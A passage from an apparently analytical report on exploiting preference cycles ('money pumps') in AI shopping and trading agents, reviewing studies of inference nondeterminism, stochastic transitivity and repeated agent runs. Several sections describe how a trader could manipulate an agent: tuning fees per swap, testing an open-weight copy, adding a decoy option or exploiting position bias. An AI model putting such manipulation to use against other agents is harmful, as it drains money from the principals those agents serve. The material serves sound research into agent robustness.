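This variation also does not protect an agent whose cycle has one very weak step. Suppose the agent prefers B to C by a gap of only 0.02. At temperature zero, server traffic may determine whether it accepts a free swap of C for B. But a $1 fee changes the gap to −0.98, and the agent refuses regardless of traffic. The trader could instead pay the agent to take that swap and charge more for the others. Small disturbances would then again matter only if the trader paid as little as possible.

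### A changed token early in the reasoning

Longer reasoning gives numerical noise more chances to change a model's output. In tests by Chu and colleagues, batching changed 0.48% of Llama 3.1 8B's tokens on a set of maths problems, counting only tokens before the texts had diverged. If every token is equally likely to change, the chance of at least one change is 62% over 200 tokens and 99% over 1,000. For a reasoning model with a rate of 1.16%, the chance is 90% over 200 tokens.

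A model can produce different text and still reach the same decision. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues where more than 90% of answers diverged, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the 12 configurations was only about one percentage point. On a harder set of 30 problems it was nine points, or almost three problems, and the length of a typical answer varied by about 9,000 tokens. Accuracy can stay the same even when individual results change, since a change of hardware may lead a model to get one more problem right and another wrong. The difference between the two sets nevertheless suggests that small disturbances affect accuracy more when the model is less sure of its conclusion.

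*Instability Floors* (2026) measured the instability of decisions by medical AI agents. At temperature zero, instability was zero for three of four models run locally and 0.027 for the fourth. It was 0.023 for a model run on a commercial service. These agents weren't trading, but the results suggest that numerical noise leaves many decisions unchanged.

The hotel agent is more vulnerable, because it picks room C if its reasoning starts with size and room A if it starts with location. If the logits for the two openings are almost equal, server traffic can determine which opening the agent uses and therefore which room it picks. The agent may strongly prefer one room by the end of either line of reasoning, so the logits at the final answer wouldn't reveal the weakness.

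An exploiter that runs an open-weight copy at temperature zero still faces this uncertainty. Verma found that changing only the attention backend, the software that calculates how tokens influence one another, altered the text on 39% to 55% of prompts. In a larger comparison that Verma cites, Pape and colleagues ran one reasoning model in five inference programs, and its score on a maths test varied by 16.6 points. Some of this variation came from different default settings, which the exploiter could correct, and the rest came from numerical differences. An exploiter therefore needs to test whole lines of reasoning under several batch sizes and software configurations, much as it would test a sampled reasoning agent.

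### What it costs to remove the noise

Batch-invariant kernels remove the effect of traffic, but they can't always use the fastest method. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short requests to an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with improved attention code took 42. The deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used inference program, reduces the throughput of Llama 3 models by up to 52% on one type of GPU, according to *IsoMoE* (2026).

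FP32 makes changes very rare, but Yuan and colleagues say it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. They propose storing the model in 16 bits and converting its weights to FP32 just before each calculation. This method used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. In tests by Chu and colleagues, however, the method took more than four times as long as ordinary BF16 on four of five models.

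Chu and colleagues suggest checking only the doubtful tokens. Their system, MarginGate, recalculates a token with a deterministic method when the gap between the two highest logits is below a threshold, and replaces the token if necessary. For Llama 3.1 8B, checking 18.56% of tokens made every tested answer deterministic and added 29% to the running time. For a reasoning model with more near-ties, MarginGate had to check almost half the tokens, which added 84.5% to the running time. A provider could apply such a system only to requests that need reproducible outputs, which might include purchases.

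A principal who uses a commercial service can't install any of this. *GYROval* reports that hosted services currently offer no guarantee of deterministic output.

### Training a model to avoid close choices

Another way to reduce the noise is to train the model so that fewer of its choices are close. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = max(0, m − gap)

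Here the gap is the difference between the model's two highest logits, and m is the margin the training aims for. The penalty is zero once the gap reaches m. The margin is set to twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured disturbance, by the same reasoning as the 2ε bound.

On a set of maths problems, batching changed 128 tokens, 35% fewer than the 197 it changed with ordinary fine-tuning. The share of answers that diverged fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. Smaller margins reduced accuracy less but prevented fewer changes.

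The training didn't make the remaining changes harder to trigger. Their median gap stayed at 0.125, because the penalty discourages close choices without preventing them, and the hardware's disturbances stay the same size. The benefit also disappeared on programming problems that weren't part of the training. All the trained models had about half a billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not apply to the models behind shopping agents.

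Wider margins could even help someone exploit an agent with a preference cycle. The penalty trains the model to widen the gap in favour of whichever token it already prefers, whether or not that choice is sensible. If this training carried over to purchases, it could make the agent accept each step of the cycle more reliably.

### Should inference be deterministic?

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that deterministic output is the wrong goal. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and producing the same one every time hides the others. They say this makes rare but dangerous outputs harder to find in testing, and makes an exploit reliably repeatable once someone has found it.

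The second objection applies directly to money pumps because an agent at temperature zero never refuses a swap in a strong cycle. The testing objection also applies to auditors, because a test at temperature zero shows which option the agent prefers but not how strongly.

Thinking Machines Lab treats unexplained variation as a fault that engineers can understand and fix, and rejects the idea that numerical noise is harmless because language models are random anyway. Fixing the fault doesn't require giving up sampling, because batch-invariant kernels keep the logits the same and the software can still draw tokens from the resulting probabilities at any temperature. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from accidental variation in the hardware, and their best arguments are for keeping the sampling.

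A principal can sample an agent's choices and still make them repeatable by using batch-invariant kernels and a new secret random seed for each offer. The trader can't predict the draw, but the principal can later replay the decision with the same seed and input to check whether the agent accepted the trade. The principal loses almost no protection by giving up the numerical noise, since a trader could already avoid most of its effect by lowering the fee by a few cents.

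## Choice experiments: do models' cycles exceed the noise?

Two teams have recently measured how consistently language models choose. They defined inconsistency differently, and their conclusions sound contradictory. Buchanan and Foster report that models rank financial portfolios with hardly any cycles. Chawla and colleagues report inconsistencies that noise around a single ranking can't explain, in nearly every model and task they tried. Only Buchanan and Foster's definition matches a majority cycle.

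### Weak and strong transitivity

Suppose an agent picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least half the time too. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least as often as it picks A over B, and at least as often as it picks B over C. An agent that gives each item a fixed score and adds the same kind of independent noise to each always satisfies the strong form, because the scores of A and C are at least as far apart as those of A and B or of B and C.

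| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 75% | Holds | Holds |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | Holds | Broken |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | Broken | Broken |

Only the agent in the last row has a majority cycle. The 90-90-60 agent has a clear order of preference, A then B then C, and usually refuses to give up A for C.

A trader can still profit from that agent's uneven preferences. If the agent answers with a single token at temperature 1, its logit gaps are 2.2 for A over B, 2.2 for B over C and 0.4 for A over C. With fixed scores, the last gap would be 4.4, the sum of the other two. In the fee model, a trader who sets a different fee for each swap would earn about 69 cents per offer from this agent, compared with 28 cents from one with fixed scores. Any violation of the strong form gives the trader some extra profit, because the gap between A and C is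 then smaller than one of the other two gaps and therefore smaller than their sum.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) uses the last two examples in the table to separate two explanations for such choices. One is that some pairs are harder to compare than others. A chooser may have a single ranking but find A and C so hard to compare that it often picks the wrong one, which produces the 90-90-60 pattern. The other is a mixture of rankings, like the three that give the hotel agent its two-thirds majorities.

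A single ranking can't produce a majority cycle, however hard the comparisons are. A mixture of fixed rankings can't produce 90-90-60, because if 90% of the draws put A above B and 90% put B above C, at least 80% do both and therefore put A above C.

An exploiter can also use the two-thirds limit on how often a mixture of fixed rankings can follow a cycle. If the copy follows each step 75% of the time, such a mixture can't explain its choices, so the principal can't hope that the agent will settle on one ranking and stop trading.

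### The same question about people

Psychologists have faced the same problem with people. In 1969, Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles, repeating each pair 20 times, and found several whose choices formed cycles. When two gambles had similar odds, these people tended to take the larger prize, but when the odds were far apart, they chose the gamble with the better odds. The hotel agent similarly switches from choosing by location to choosing by size.

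Even with 20 repetitions, someone whose true rate of picking A is 55% will pick B more often in about a quarter of such tests. Later researchers therefore asked whether the cycles were sampling error or whether people were switching between consistent rankings. Ok and Tserenjigmid pooled Tversky's data with a 2011 experiment by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, for a total of 26 people. Four of them had cyclic majorities that a mixture of rankings could explain. The number rises to seven if we count violations of a condition between weak and strong stochastic transitivity.

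Ok and Tserenjigmid don't accept that choosing from a mixture of coherent preferences makes a person rational. They imagine a politician who tosses a coin each time the same issue comes up to decide whether to argue as a committed republican or a committed socialist. Most people would call this politician inconsistent, although each set of opinions is coherent.

Si analysed two further experiments, on snack foods and on the similarity of images. In the first, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. This violates the strong form of stochastic transitivity. Si shows that people with different fixed rankings could together produce these exact figures, and that a mixture of rankings explained both experiments better than difficulty in comparing the options did. But these choices came from many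 people, and it is less obvious why a single model would have several rankings.

### Twelve models choosing between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios and reply with one letter. One question offered a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, or one with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. Buchanan and Foster set the temperature to 1 and averaged the answers across both orders of the options to remove position bias.

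Buchanan and Foster tested transitivity on three portfolios at a time. The open-weight models faced 180 such triples, and a third of the pairs were designed so that the two portfolios were almost equal in value. They scored a triple only if the first two choices formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, and counted it as consistent if the third choice agreed, in this case A over C. A model without cycles scores 1 on this measure, and one that chooses at random in every pair scores about 0.5.

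| Model | Data | Transitivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | Logits | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Logits | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Qwen 3 14B | Logits | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Logits | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Logits | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Logits | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Logits | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Log-probabilities | 0.987 | 0.802 |
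| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Samples | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Samples | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | Samples | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | Samples | 1.000 | 0.586 |

The logits contain no sampling noise, so the majority cycles found in six of the seven open-weight models are real, at least for this wording and with position bias averaged out. Qwen 3 8B has one in about every 23 scored triples. The share among all triples is smaller, because the scoring leaves out many consistent triples but no cycles. Buchanan and Foster count the cycles but don't report how strong the preferences in them are, so a trader couldn't tell from these scores what fee the models would pay.

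The lowest score, 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, is harder to interpret because it comes from 25 sampled answers per question and Haiku has a strong position bias. When the two portfolios were identical, Haiku chose its favoured position about 96% of the time on average. (The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score, but its results table includes Haiku's 0.857.)

Suppose a model has a position bias of that size and a true logit gap of 0.4 in favour of A. It then picks the favoured position almost every time in both orders, so only the few exceptions can show its preference. With 25 answers in each order, the exceptions favour A in 54% of tests, favour B in 17% and tie in 29%. Buchanan and Foster's formula counts a tie on the third pair as a failure, although a tie isn't a cycle. Some of Haiku's apparent cycles could therefore be ties or sampling errors.

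The perfect scores from samples are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a tie on either of the first two pairs removes the triple from the test, so a strong position bias can hide close choices. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 1.000 even though it picked the same position essentially every time when the portfolios were identical.

The wording of the prompt made some difference. Buchanan and Foster repeated the tests on the open-weight models with two other prompts. Gemma 2's transitivity fell from 0.986 to 0.890 with one of them, while Qwen 3 14B's rose from 0.983 to 1.000.

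Position mattered much more than cycles. Position decided a choice if the model preferred the same position in both orders. This never happened with the open-weight models when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of choices when higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% when the portfolios were almost equal in value.

### What a worse third option does

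The last column of the table measures whether adding a plainly worse third portfolio changes the odds between the first two. The score is 2/(1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in the log-odds. It equals 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they change by a factor of three. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a log-odds change of about 2.7, enough to raise the probability of choosing one of the two over the other from 50% to 94%.

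These scores partly reflect how strong a model's preferences are. The same improvement in a portfolio changes Gemma 4's logits about 38 times as much as Llama 3.1 8B's, and the score is not adjusted for this. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the same target attitude to risk but with target logit-gap scales of 1, 2 and 4. These versions scored 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496 respectively.

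A room seller might exploit the effect by listing an obviously bad room beside the one it wants the agent to take. The score gives only the size of the change, not its direction, so the seller would have to try the extra room on the copy to learn whether it helps.

### Jokes, dilemmas, cities and isotopes

Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the US city with more people, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model saw all 1,225 pairs in each task, in four wordings and both orders, and answered each version repeatedly at its default temperature. Reasoning models could think before choosing.

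The researchers then tested whether one ranking with independent noise could explain the answers:

1. Calculate each item's average win rate against the other 49.
2. Put the items of each triple in order of those rates, and measure how far the top item's win rate over the bottom one falls short of what the strong form requires.
3. Average the shortfalls over all triples, counting zero where there is none.
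4. Fit a rising curve that turns the difference between two items' average win rates into a choice probability.
5. Simulate 1,000 sets of answers from the curve, with the same number of queries per pair, and count how many have an average shortfall as large as the real one.

The curve can take any rising shape, so the test doesn't depend on the logistic formula. But the test approximates hidden scores with average win rates, which works best when the scores aren't very spread out.

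The real answers were significantly less consistent than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. To check that the mixture of prompts wasn't responsible, Chawla and colleagues repeated the test for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The real answers were still less consistent, significantly so at the 5% level, in every case they list.

The size of the excess varied widely. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the average shortfall was only 0.02 percentage points more than noise would produce. Across models, the excess ranged from 1.1 to 5.8 points on jokes and from 2.6 to 9.2 points on the moral dilemmas. With thousands of comparisons, even a very small excess can be statistically significant.

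The shortfall measures breaks of the strong form, so both a 90-90-60 agent and an agent with a cycle would add to it. Some of the breaks are real majority cycles. In one, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The results tables don't show how common these cycles are, so the study gives no estimate of how many a trader could exploit with one fixed fee.

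The item labels could also explain some of the excess. Chawla and colleagues replaced the usual A and B with random letters, but their published procedure draws two letters for each pair and keeps them for all of that pair's queries. Suppose a model favours the letter K by 0.4 in its logits. Given two equally funny jokes, it would pick the one labelled K about 60% of the time, in both orders and under every wording. Each pair would have its own fixed bias, which could look like inconsistent preferences among the jokes. The researchers mention a separate check for labels but concentrate on wording and order. Drawing new letters for every query would average out this bias.

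### How many rankings does a model have?

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model's choices come from several consistent rankings. Their mixture model draws one of up to five rankings, each with its own scores, then either tosses a fair coin or chooses according to the scores, with some noise. They included the coin toss because language models often decline to choose, especially in moral dilemmas, and may state that they are picking at random.

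They summarise each fit with an effective number of rankings. Two equally common rankings count as 2, while a 90–10 split between two rankings counts as about 1.4. Asterisks mark fits that didn't meet their reliability standards.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
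| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The best evidence for the mixture is that it successfully predicted choices on pairs it wasn't fitted to. The researchers left out a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the mixture to the rest, and predicted the missing choices. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

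A model's rankings can vary because its beliefs vary, even if its values stay the same. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one. A shopping agent with similarly unstable beliefs about hotels could choose inconsistently even if it always wanted the largest room.

The mixture doesn't explain every result. In eight of the 28 combinations, the fit gave a single ranking, although the earlier test had rejected a single ranking with independent noise in all eight. Hard comparisons or letter bias might account for those cases. Estimates close to five rankings are also doubtful, because five was the maximum the model allowed, and in tests on artificial data it recovered five rankings less accurately than fewer rankings.

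Even if a mixture of rankings correctly describes an agent's choices, its majority choices may not form a cycle. If the agent draws one fixed ranking more than half the time, the majority choices all follow that ranking. A cycle therefore needs at least three fixed rankings, with none drawn more than half the time. In human answers to the moral dilemmas, Chawla and colleagues found three components, the largest with a weight of 59%. If those were fixed rankings, the majority choices would all follow the largest one. The fitted components include some noise, so this is only a rough guide to which models could have cycles.

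### Why the two experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. Buchanan and Foster looked for violations of the weak form, and Chawla and colleagues looked for violations of the strong form. The latter are easier to produce, so a model can pass the first test and fail the second.

Both experiments included Gemma 4 31B. It scored 0.968 for transitivity on portfolios, and its excess shortfall in the other study was between 1.1 and 3.3 percentage points, depending on the task. These results are compatible, because the model could have a few majority cycles and a larger number of preferences whose strengths are inconsistent with each other.

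The items being compared probably matter too. A portfolio in Buchanan and Foster's experiment is just two numbers, so a model can rank portfolios with a simple formula. Every model was risk-averse, and one formula combining return and risk explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' logit gaps. A joke or a moral dilemma has many features, and different comparisons can bring out different ones.

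Goods for sale fall between portfolios and jokes. Gift cards with a face value and an expiry date are much like portfolios, so an agent will probably rank them consistently. Hotels with photographs and hundreds of reviews are closer to jokes, so an exploiter would have a better chance of finding cycles among them, but hotel bookings may also be harder to resell.

The studies also differed in the form of the answer, since one team required a single letter straight away, while the other accepted a structured reply and let some models reason first. Reasoning could create a mixture, since a model may start with a different consideration each time. But reasoning can't be the only cause, because Qwen 2.5 14B, which isn't a reasoning model, had an effective count of 4.48 on half-lives. Buchanan and Foster tried four of their models with reasoning, but they reported position bias and preference strength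 rather than transitivity.

### One utility function with noise

Apparent cycles may instead be noise around a single utility function. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. According to Chawla and colleagues, the paper fitted a Thurstonian model to language models' pairwise choices. A Thurstonian model adds random shocks to fixed scores, as temperature sampling does, but draws them from a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel distribution.

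If this description were exactly right, a language model would have no majority cycles, and a trader could profit only from its random mistakes. Lucassen and colleagues found fewer cycles in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5-turbo, which gives the description some support. The nearly perfect portfolio rankings of most models also support it.

Chawla and colleagues object that fitting a single set of scores assumes that the inconsistencies are noise. The fitted scores always form a consistent ranking, even if the AI model's preferences contain a cycle. Coin-toss answers are also a problem. If a model picks at random because it doesn't want to choose between two lives, the fit treats them as almost equally valuable.

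A close overall fit doesn't rule out cycles either. Buchanan and Foster's formula for return and risk explained 98% of the variation in Gemma 4's logit gaps, but about 3% of that model's scored triples were cyclic. A single utility function may therefore summarize a model's preferences well and still miss the cycle a trader is looking for.

### How long does a ranking last?

Neither experiment measured whether a model keeps the same ranking through a series of trades. Chawla and colleagues' mixture model draws a new ranking for every comparison, and they fit it to the total number of wins for each pair. They sent every question as a separate request, so there was no conversation in which a ranking could have lasted. Buchanan and Foster also used isolated sessions.

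The trader's income depends on this, as the hotel agent with three equally likely rankings showed, but we can't determine this from win counts for separate pairs.

A researcher could find out by offering whole laps within one conversation, which is the same test an exploiter can run on the copy. A model might fail to complete laps there only because its earlier answers are in the conversation and it keeps its new answers consistent with them. That consistency would protect the agent just as well as a lasting ranking would, provided its earlier choices are still in its input when the next offer arrives.

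## Repeated runs of trading and shopping agents

A deployed agent makes a series of decisions, reading prices or web pages before each one. It may keep a memory, and it holds whatever it bought earlier. Several teams have run whole agents repeatedly on the same inputs. The results ranged from nearly identical runs to runs whose yearly returns differed by 50 percentage points.

### Trading the same year five times

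In *AlphaForgeBench*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six commercial models trade Bitcoin at daily prices throughout 2025. Each day the model received the past 30 days of prices and some standard technical indicators, and output buy, hold or sell. Buying put all the money into Bitcoin and selling took all of it out, with no trading costs. Each model traded through the year five times at temperature 0 and five times at 0.7.

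| Model | Agreement at temperature 0 | Agreement at 0.7 | Share of "hold" | Returns at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 88% | About 80% | −20% to +5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 81% | About 80% | Mostly losses |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84% | 68% | 75–80% | −40% to +10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 71% or 79% | About 75% | −30% to +10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 76% | 73% | 55–60% | −40% to −10% |
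| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 59% | Most days | −50% to about 0% |

The paper gives both figures for Claude at 0.7, and in one passage it puts DeepSeek's best return at +40% rather than +10%.

It also describes most of the agreement figures as pairwise rates, meaning the share of days on which two runs chose the same action. GPT-5.2's 88% can't be a pairwise rate. Its five runs were not unanimous on 40% of days, and on each of those days at least four of the ten pairs disagreed, so its pairwise rate was at most 84%. The 88% makes more sense as the average share of the five runs that chose the day's most common action. For Gemini 3 Pro, the table uses the paper's step-by-step figure, which seems to be the same measure. The model's pairwise rates were only 36% to 48% at temperature 0.

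Even a model that chooses at random, regardless of the market, can score high on this measure of agreement. If it chose "hold" 80% of the time and "buy" and "sell" 10% each, its five runs would score about 80%. GPT-5.2 scores clearly higher. A random model that held 75% of the time would score 76%, so Claude's 79% is weak evidence of consistent judgement. Grok trades more often, and a random model with the same action frequencies would score only about 65%, so Grok's 76% is stronger evidence of consistency than it first appears. Gemini 3 Pro's 61% is not far above the 56% expected from choosing each of the three actions with equal probability.

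Changing the temperature made almost no difference to GPT-5.2's choices. Its preferences may have been too strong for temperature to matter, or the setting may not have been applied, since users report that GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature only when its reasoning is off.

### How one different trade affects the rest of the year

Zhang and colleagues argue that one different action early in the year can lead to entirely different later decisions. This would happen if the agent's input included its holdings or past trades. But the prompt they describe contains only prices and indicators, so the model's input on 1 June is the same whatever it did in March.

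An early difference between runs can still affect later results because it changes what the agent owns. Suppose an agent has all its money in Bitcoin in two runs, and on 10 March it sells in one run and holds in the other. It then answers "hold" for 30 days in both runs while the price falls 20%. The agent loses a fifth of its money in the run where it kept the Bitcoin and nothing in the other, although 30 of its 31 answers were the same.

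This kind of divergence ends quickly, because the two runs are in the same position again as soon as both answer "buy" or both answer "sell". If they agree on every later day and trade on one day in five, that takes five days on average. Any gain or loss made in between remains, but a 50-point spread over a year probably takes many separate disagreements.

If an agent has a memory, an early trade changes what it reads later. Earlier trades also matter in a money pump, because the next offer the agent receives depends on which room it holds.

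The models also often reversed themselves, buying soon after selling or the other way round. A dealer could profit from this without finding a preference cycle. An agent that chooses at random each day, with an 80% chance of holding, 10% of buying and 10% of selling, would trade on about 36 days a year, because buying does nothing when it already owns Bitcoin and selling does nothing when it owns none. At 0.1% per trade, it would pay about 3.6% of its money a year in trading costs.

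### Agents that repeat themselves

*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) found much steadier behaviour. The study ran 40 agents on each of three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and gave each agent the age, gender and field of study of a real person. In the main task, an agent sold an item in each of 60 auctions. It set a reserve price, the lowest price it would accept, between 0 and 100, and could adjust after learning its profit from each auction. In the other task, an agent ordered newspapers each day for 30 days before knowing that day's demand.

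Feng and colleagues ran each configuration three times. The sequences of prices, orders and profits correlated above 0.99 between runs. They also tried temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, described the results as consistent, and then used a temperature of 1 for the main experiments.

A correlation of 0.99 between runs means that random differences made up about 1% of the variance in the answers, so their standard deviation was about a tenth of the answers' overall standard deviation. For GPT-4o's reserve prices, which had a standard deviation of 11.7, that is about 1.2. If the researchers averaged the 40 agents' answers before comparing runs, individual agents could have varied much more.

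The agents' prices also showed little variety. GPT-4o's prices had an entropy of 1.43 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among fewer than three prices. The human sellers' prices had an entropy of 5.08 bits, equivalent to about 34 prices.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be on the Panel?*, came closer to exact repetition. In their system, a language model plays six well-known traders, who each recommend daily whether to buy, sell or hold one stock, and a manager then decides. The researchers ran the open model gpt-oss-120b at temperature zero on their own servers, with software that prevented other requests from affecting a reply. Runs weeks apart gave identical replies to identical prompts in over 99.8% of calls.

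Six traders and a manager make 1,743 calls per stock over the 249 trading days in the test, so if 99.8% of the replies matched, three or four per stock would differ over the year. Replies that differ in wording can still recommend the same trade. The traders never see their own record, so a changed reply doesn't alter what they read the next day.

Yang and colleagues also rebuilt FinMem, an earlier trading agent that does learn from its own trades. Three runs of FinMem, each starting with an empty memory, produced average returns over eight stocks within one percentage point of each other. There was no sign that small differences between runs grew into large ones, though the averages could hide differences on individual stocks.

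FinMem's returns varied far more with its memory than between runs. It returned 18.6% when it started with an empty memory and 7.9% after practicing on two years of earlier prices. If an exploiter copies the model but not its memory, the copy may therefore differ from the live agent much more than two runs of the same agent differ from each other.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Decision | Measure | How the model ran |
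|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Buy, hold or sell Bitcoin | Matching actions, returns | Commercial services, temperature 0 and 0.7 |
| Feng and colleagues | A price or a quantity | Correlation between runs | Commercial models, mainly temperature 1 |
| Yang and colleagues | Buy, hold or sell a stock | Identical replies, average return | Own servers, temperature 0, batch effects removed |

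Zhang et al. and Yang et al. set almost the same task, an all-or-nothing trade every day, and both used temperature zero. The most obvious difference is how the models were served. Deterministic serving removes the numerical noise that can change a commercial model's answer at temperature zero. But the studies also used different models, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gap in their results is due to serving. Running one open model on the Bitcoin task with and without batch-invariant kernels would measure the effect of serving alone.

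How the models were served can't explain the auction results, because GPT-4o and Claude are commercial models and the agents ran at temperature 1. The type of answer matters more there. A small change in an agent's judgement moves a reserve price from 20 to 21, but it can move a Bitcoin trader from investing all its money to selling everything. The tasks also differ in how clear the right answer is. The newspaper problem has a best order quantity that follows from the price and the cost, while 30 days of Bitcoin prices don't make the next day's best trade obvious. An agent is probably close to indifferent on many days, which is when noise affects its choice most.

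A swap offer has features of both tasks. The agent accepts or rejects it, as in a trade, but the fee can be far from the agent's limit. If a selling agent's lowest acceptable price varies around $20 with a standard deviation of $1.20, it accepts a $20 offer about half the time and a $23 offer about 99% of the time. An exploiter can look for swaps where the agent is far from indifferent, so the Bitcoin results probably overstate how much noise would interfere with a well-chosen cycle.

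### Which product the shopping agent picks

Shopping experiments are closer to a swap, because the agent chooses between goods. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), an agent chose one of eight products for a typical customer on a mock shopping site. The products appeared in two rows of four, and the researchers shuffled their positions in each of the 1,000 trials per product category.

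Claude Sonnet 4 picked the same Fitbit fitness watch in 45% of trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each picked it in about 25%. The agents never picked some of the staplers.

The experiment shuffled the page for every trial, so the 45% is an average across layouts, not the acceptance probability for a fixed page. Claude might choose the watch with a 45% chance on every page, or it might always choose it in 45% of the layouts and never in the others. An exploiter who controls the layout would earn much more in the second case. Repeating each layout several times would show which is true.

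In another experiment, the researchers also randomized prices, ratings, review counts and badges, and fitted McFadden's conditional logit model to the choices. The table shows how much each change adds to a product's score, in the same units as a difference between logits at temperature 1.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
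| "Overall Pick" badge | 1.06 | 0.80 | 1.90 |
| Rating 0.1 points higher | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Price 10% lower | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The random shock to each product's score has a standard deviation of 1.28 in these units. For Claude, moving a product to the top row raises its score by almost one standard deviation of this noise, while a 10% discount raises it by about an eighth of one. If Claude were otherwise equally likely to buy either of two products, moving one to the top row would raise its probability of sale from 50% to 77%, and the discount would raise it to 54%.

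The shocks include everything the fitted formula leaves out, such as a preference for a particular product when it appears next to another. Some of this would repeat if the agent saw the same page again, so the variation between runs is probably smaller than the shocks. That would make the effects of position, badges and ratings larger by comparison. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't remove the position effects.

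### Small price differences can be decisive

When products are otherwise identical, agents respond to a small discount much more strongly than the table suggests. In a further test by Allouah and colleagues, eight listings were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. The fitted formula for GPT-4.1 predicts that it would choose the cheaper listing about 13% of the time, barely above the one-in-eight rate of random choice. It did so 91% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 99.5% of the time. Older models chose it less often, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed it in 64% of trials.

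Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, found a similar pattern with 17 models. Their agents opened two product pages in a simulated shop and put the better product in the cart. When the two products had different ratings, being cheaper raised a product's chance of a sale by 15 to 34 percentage points for 13 of the models. When the ratings were equal, the effect of price grew for most models and reached 93 points for Llama 4 Maverick. The agents responded mostly to which product was cheaper, and larger price gaps added little.

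If agents treat fees this way, the fee model is wrong to assume that every dollar counts equally, and the error matters to both sides. An agent might refuse to pay even one cent to swap between rooms it considers equal. But when it sees a clear difference in quality, raising the fee from $1 to $3 might hardly make it refuse more often.

Such large effects also limit how much randomness there can be. In a choice between two products, a 93-point effect means the agent picked the cheaper one about 97% of the time, so random variation and all other influences together changed about 3% of choices. The low temperature of 0.1 explains some of this consistency, since it turns a 57% preference at temperature 1 into a 95% one. But OpenAI's o3 still chose the cheaper product about 92% of the time at temperature 1.

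Page order had equally strong effects in some models. GPT-4.1 Nano was about 90 percentage points more likely to choose the product it viewed first. Human participants choosing between the same pairs showed much weaker effects of 4 points for order, 5 for a higher rating and 9 for a lower price.

Cherep and colleagues tested 1,500 configurations per model for each of three sets of product pairs. Running each configuration once would take 76,500 trials across the 17 models, close to the actual total of just over 80,000, so most configurations probably ran only once. The design works well for measuring the average effect of a price or a badge, but it can't show how often an agent would change its answer if shown the same page again.

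### Changes between August and September

Allouah and colleagues repeated their choice experiment after about seven weeks. The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 hardly changed, so measurements an exploiter took in early August would still have worked in late September. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row grew by a statistically significant amount.

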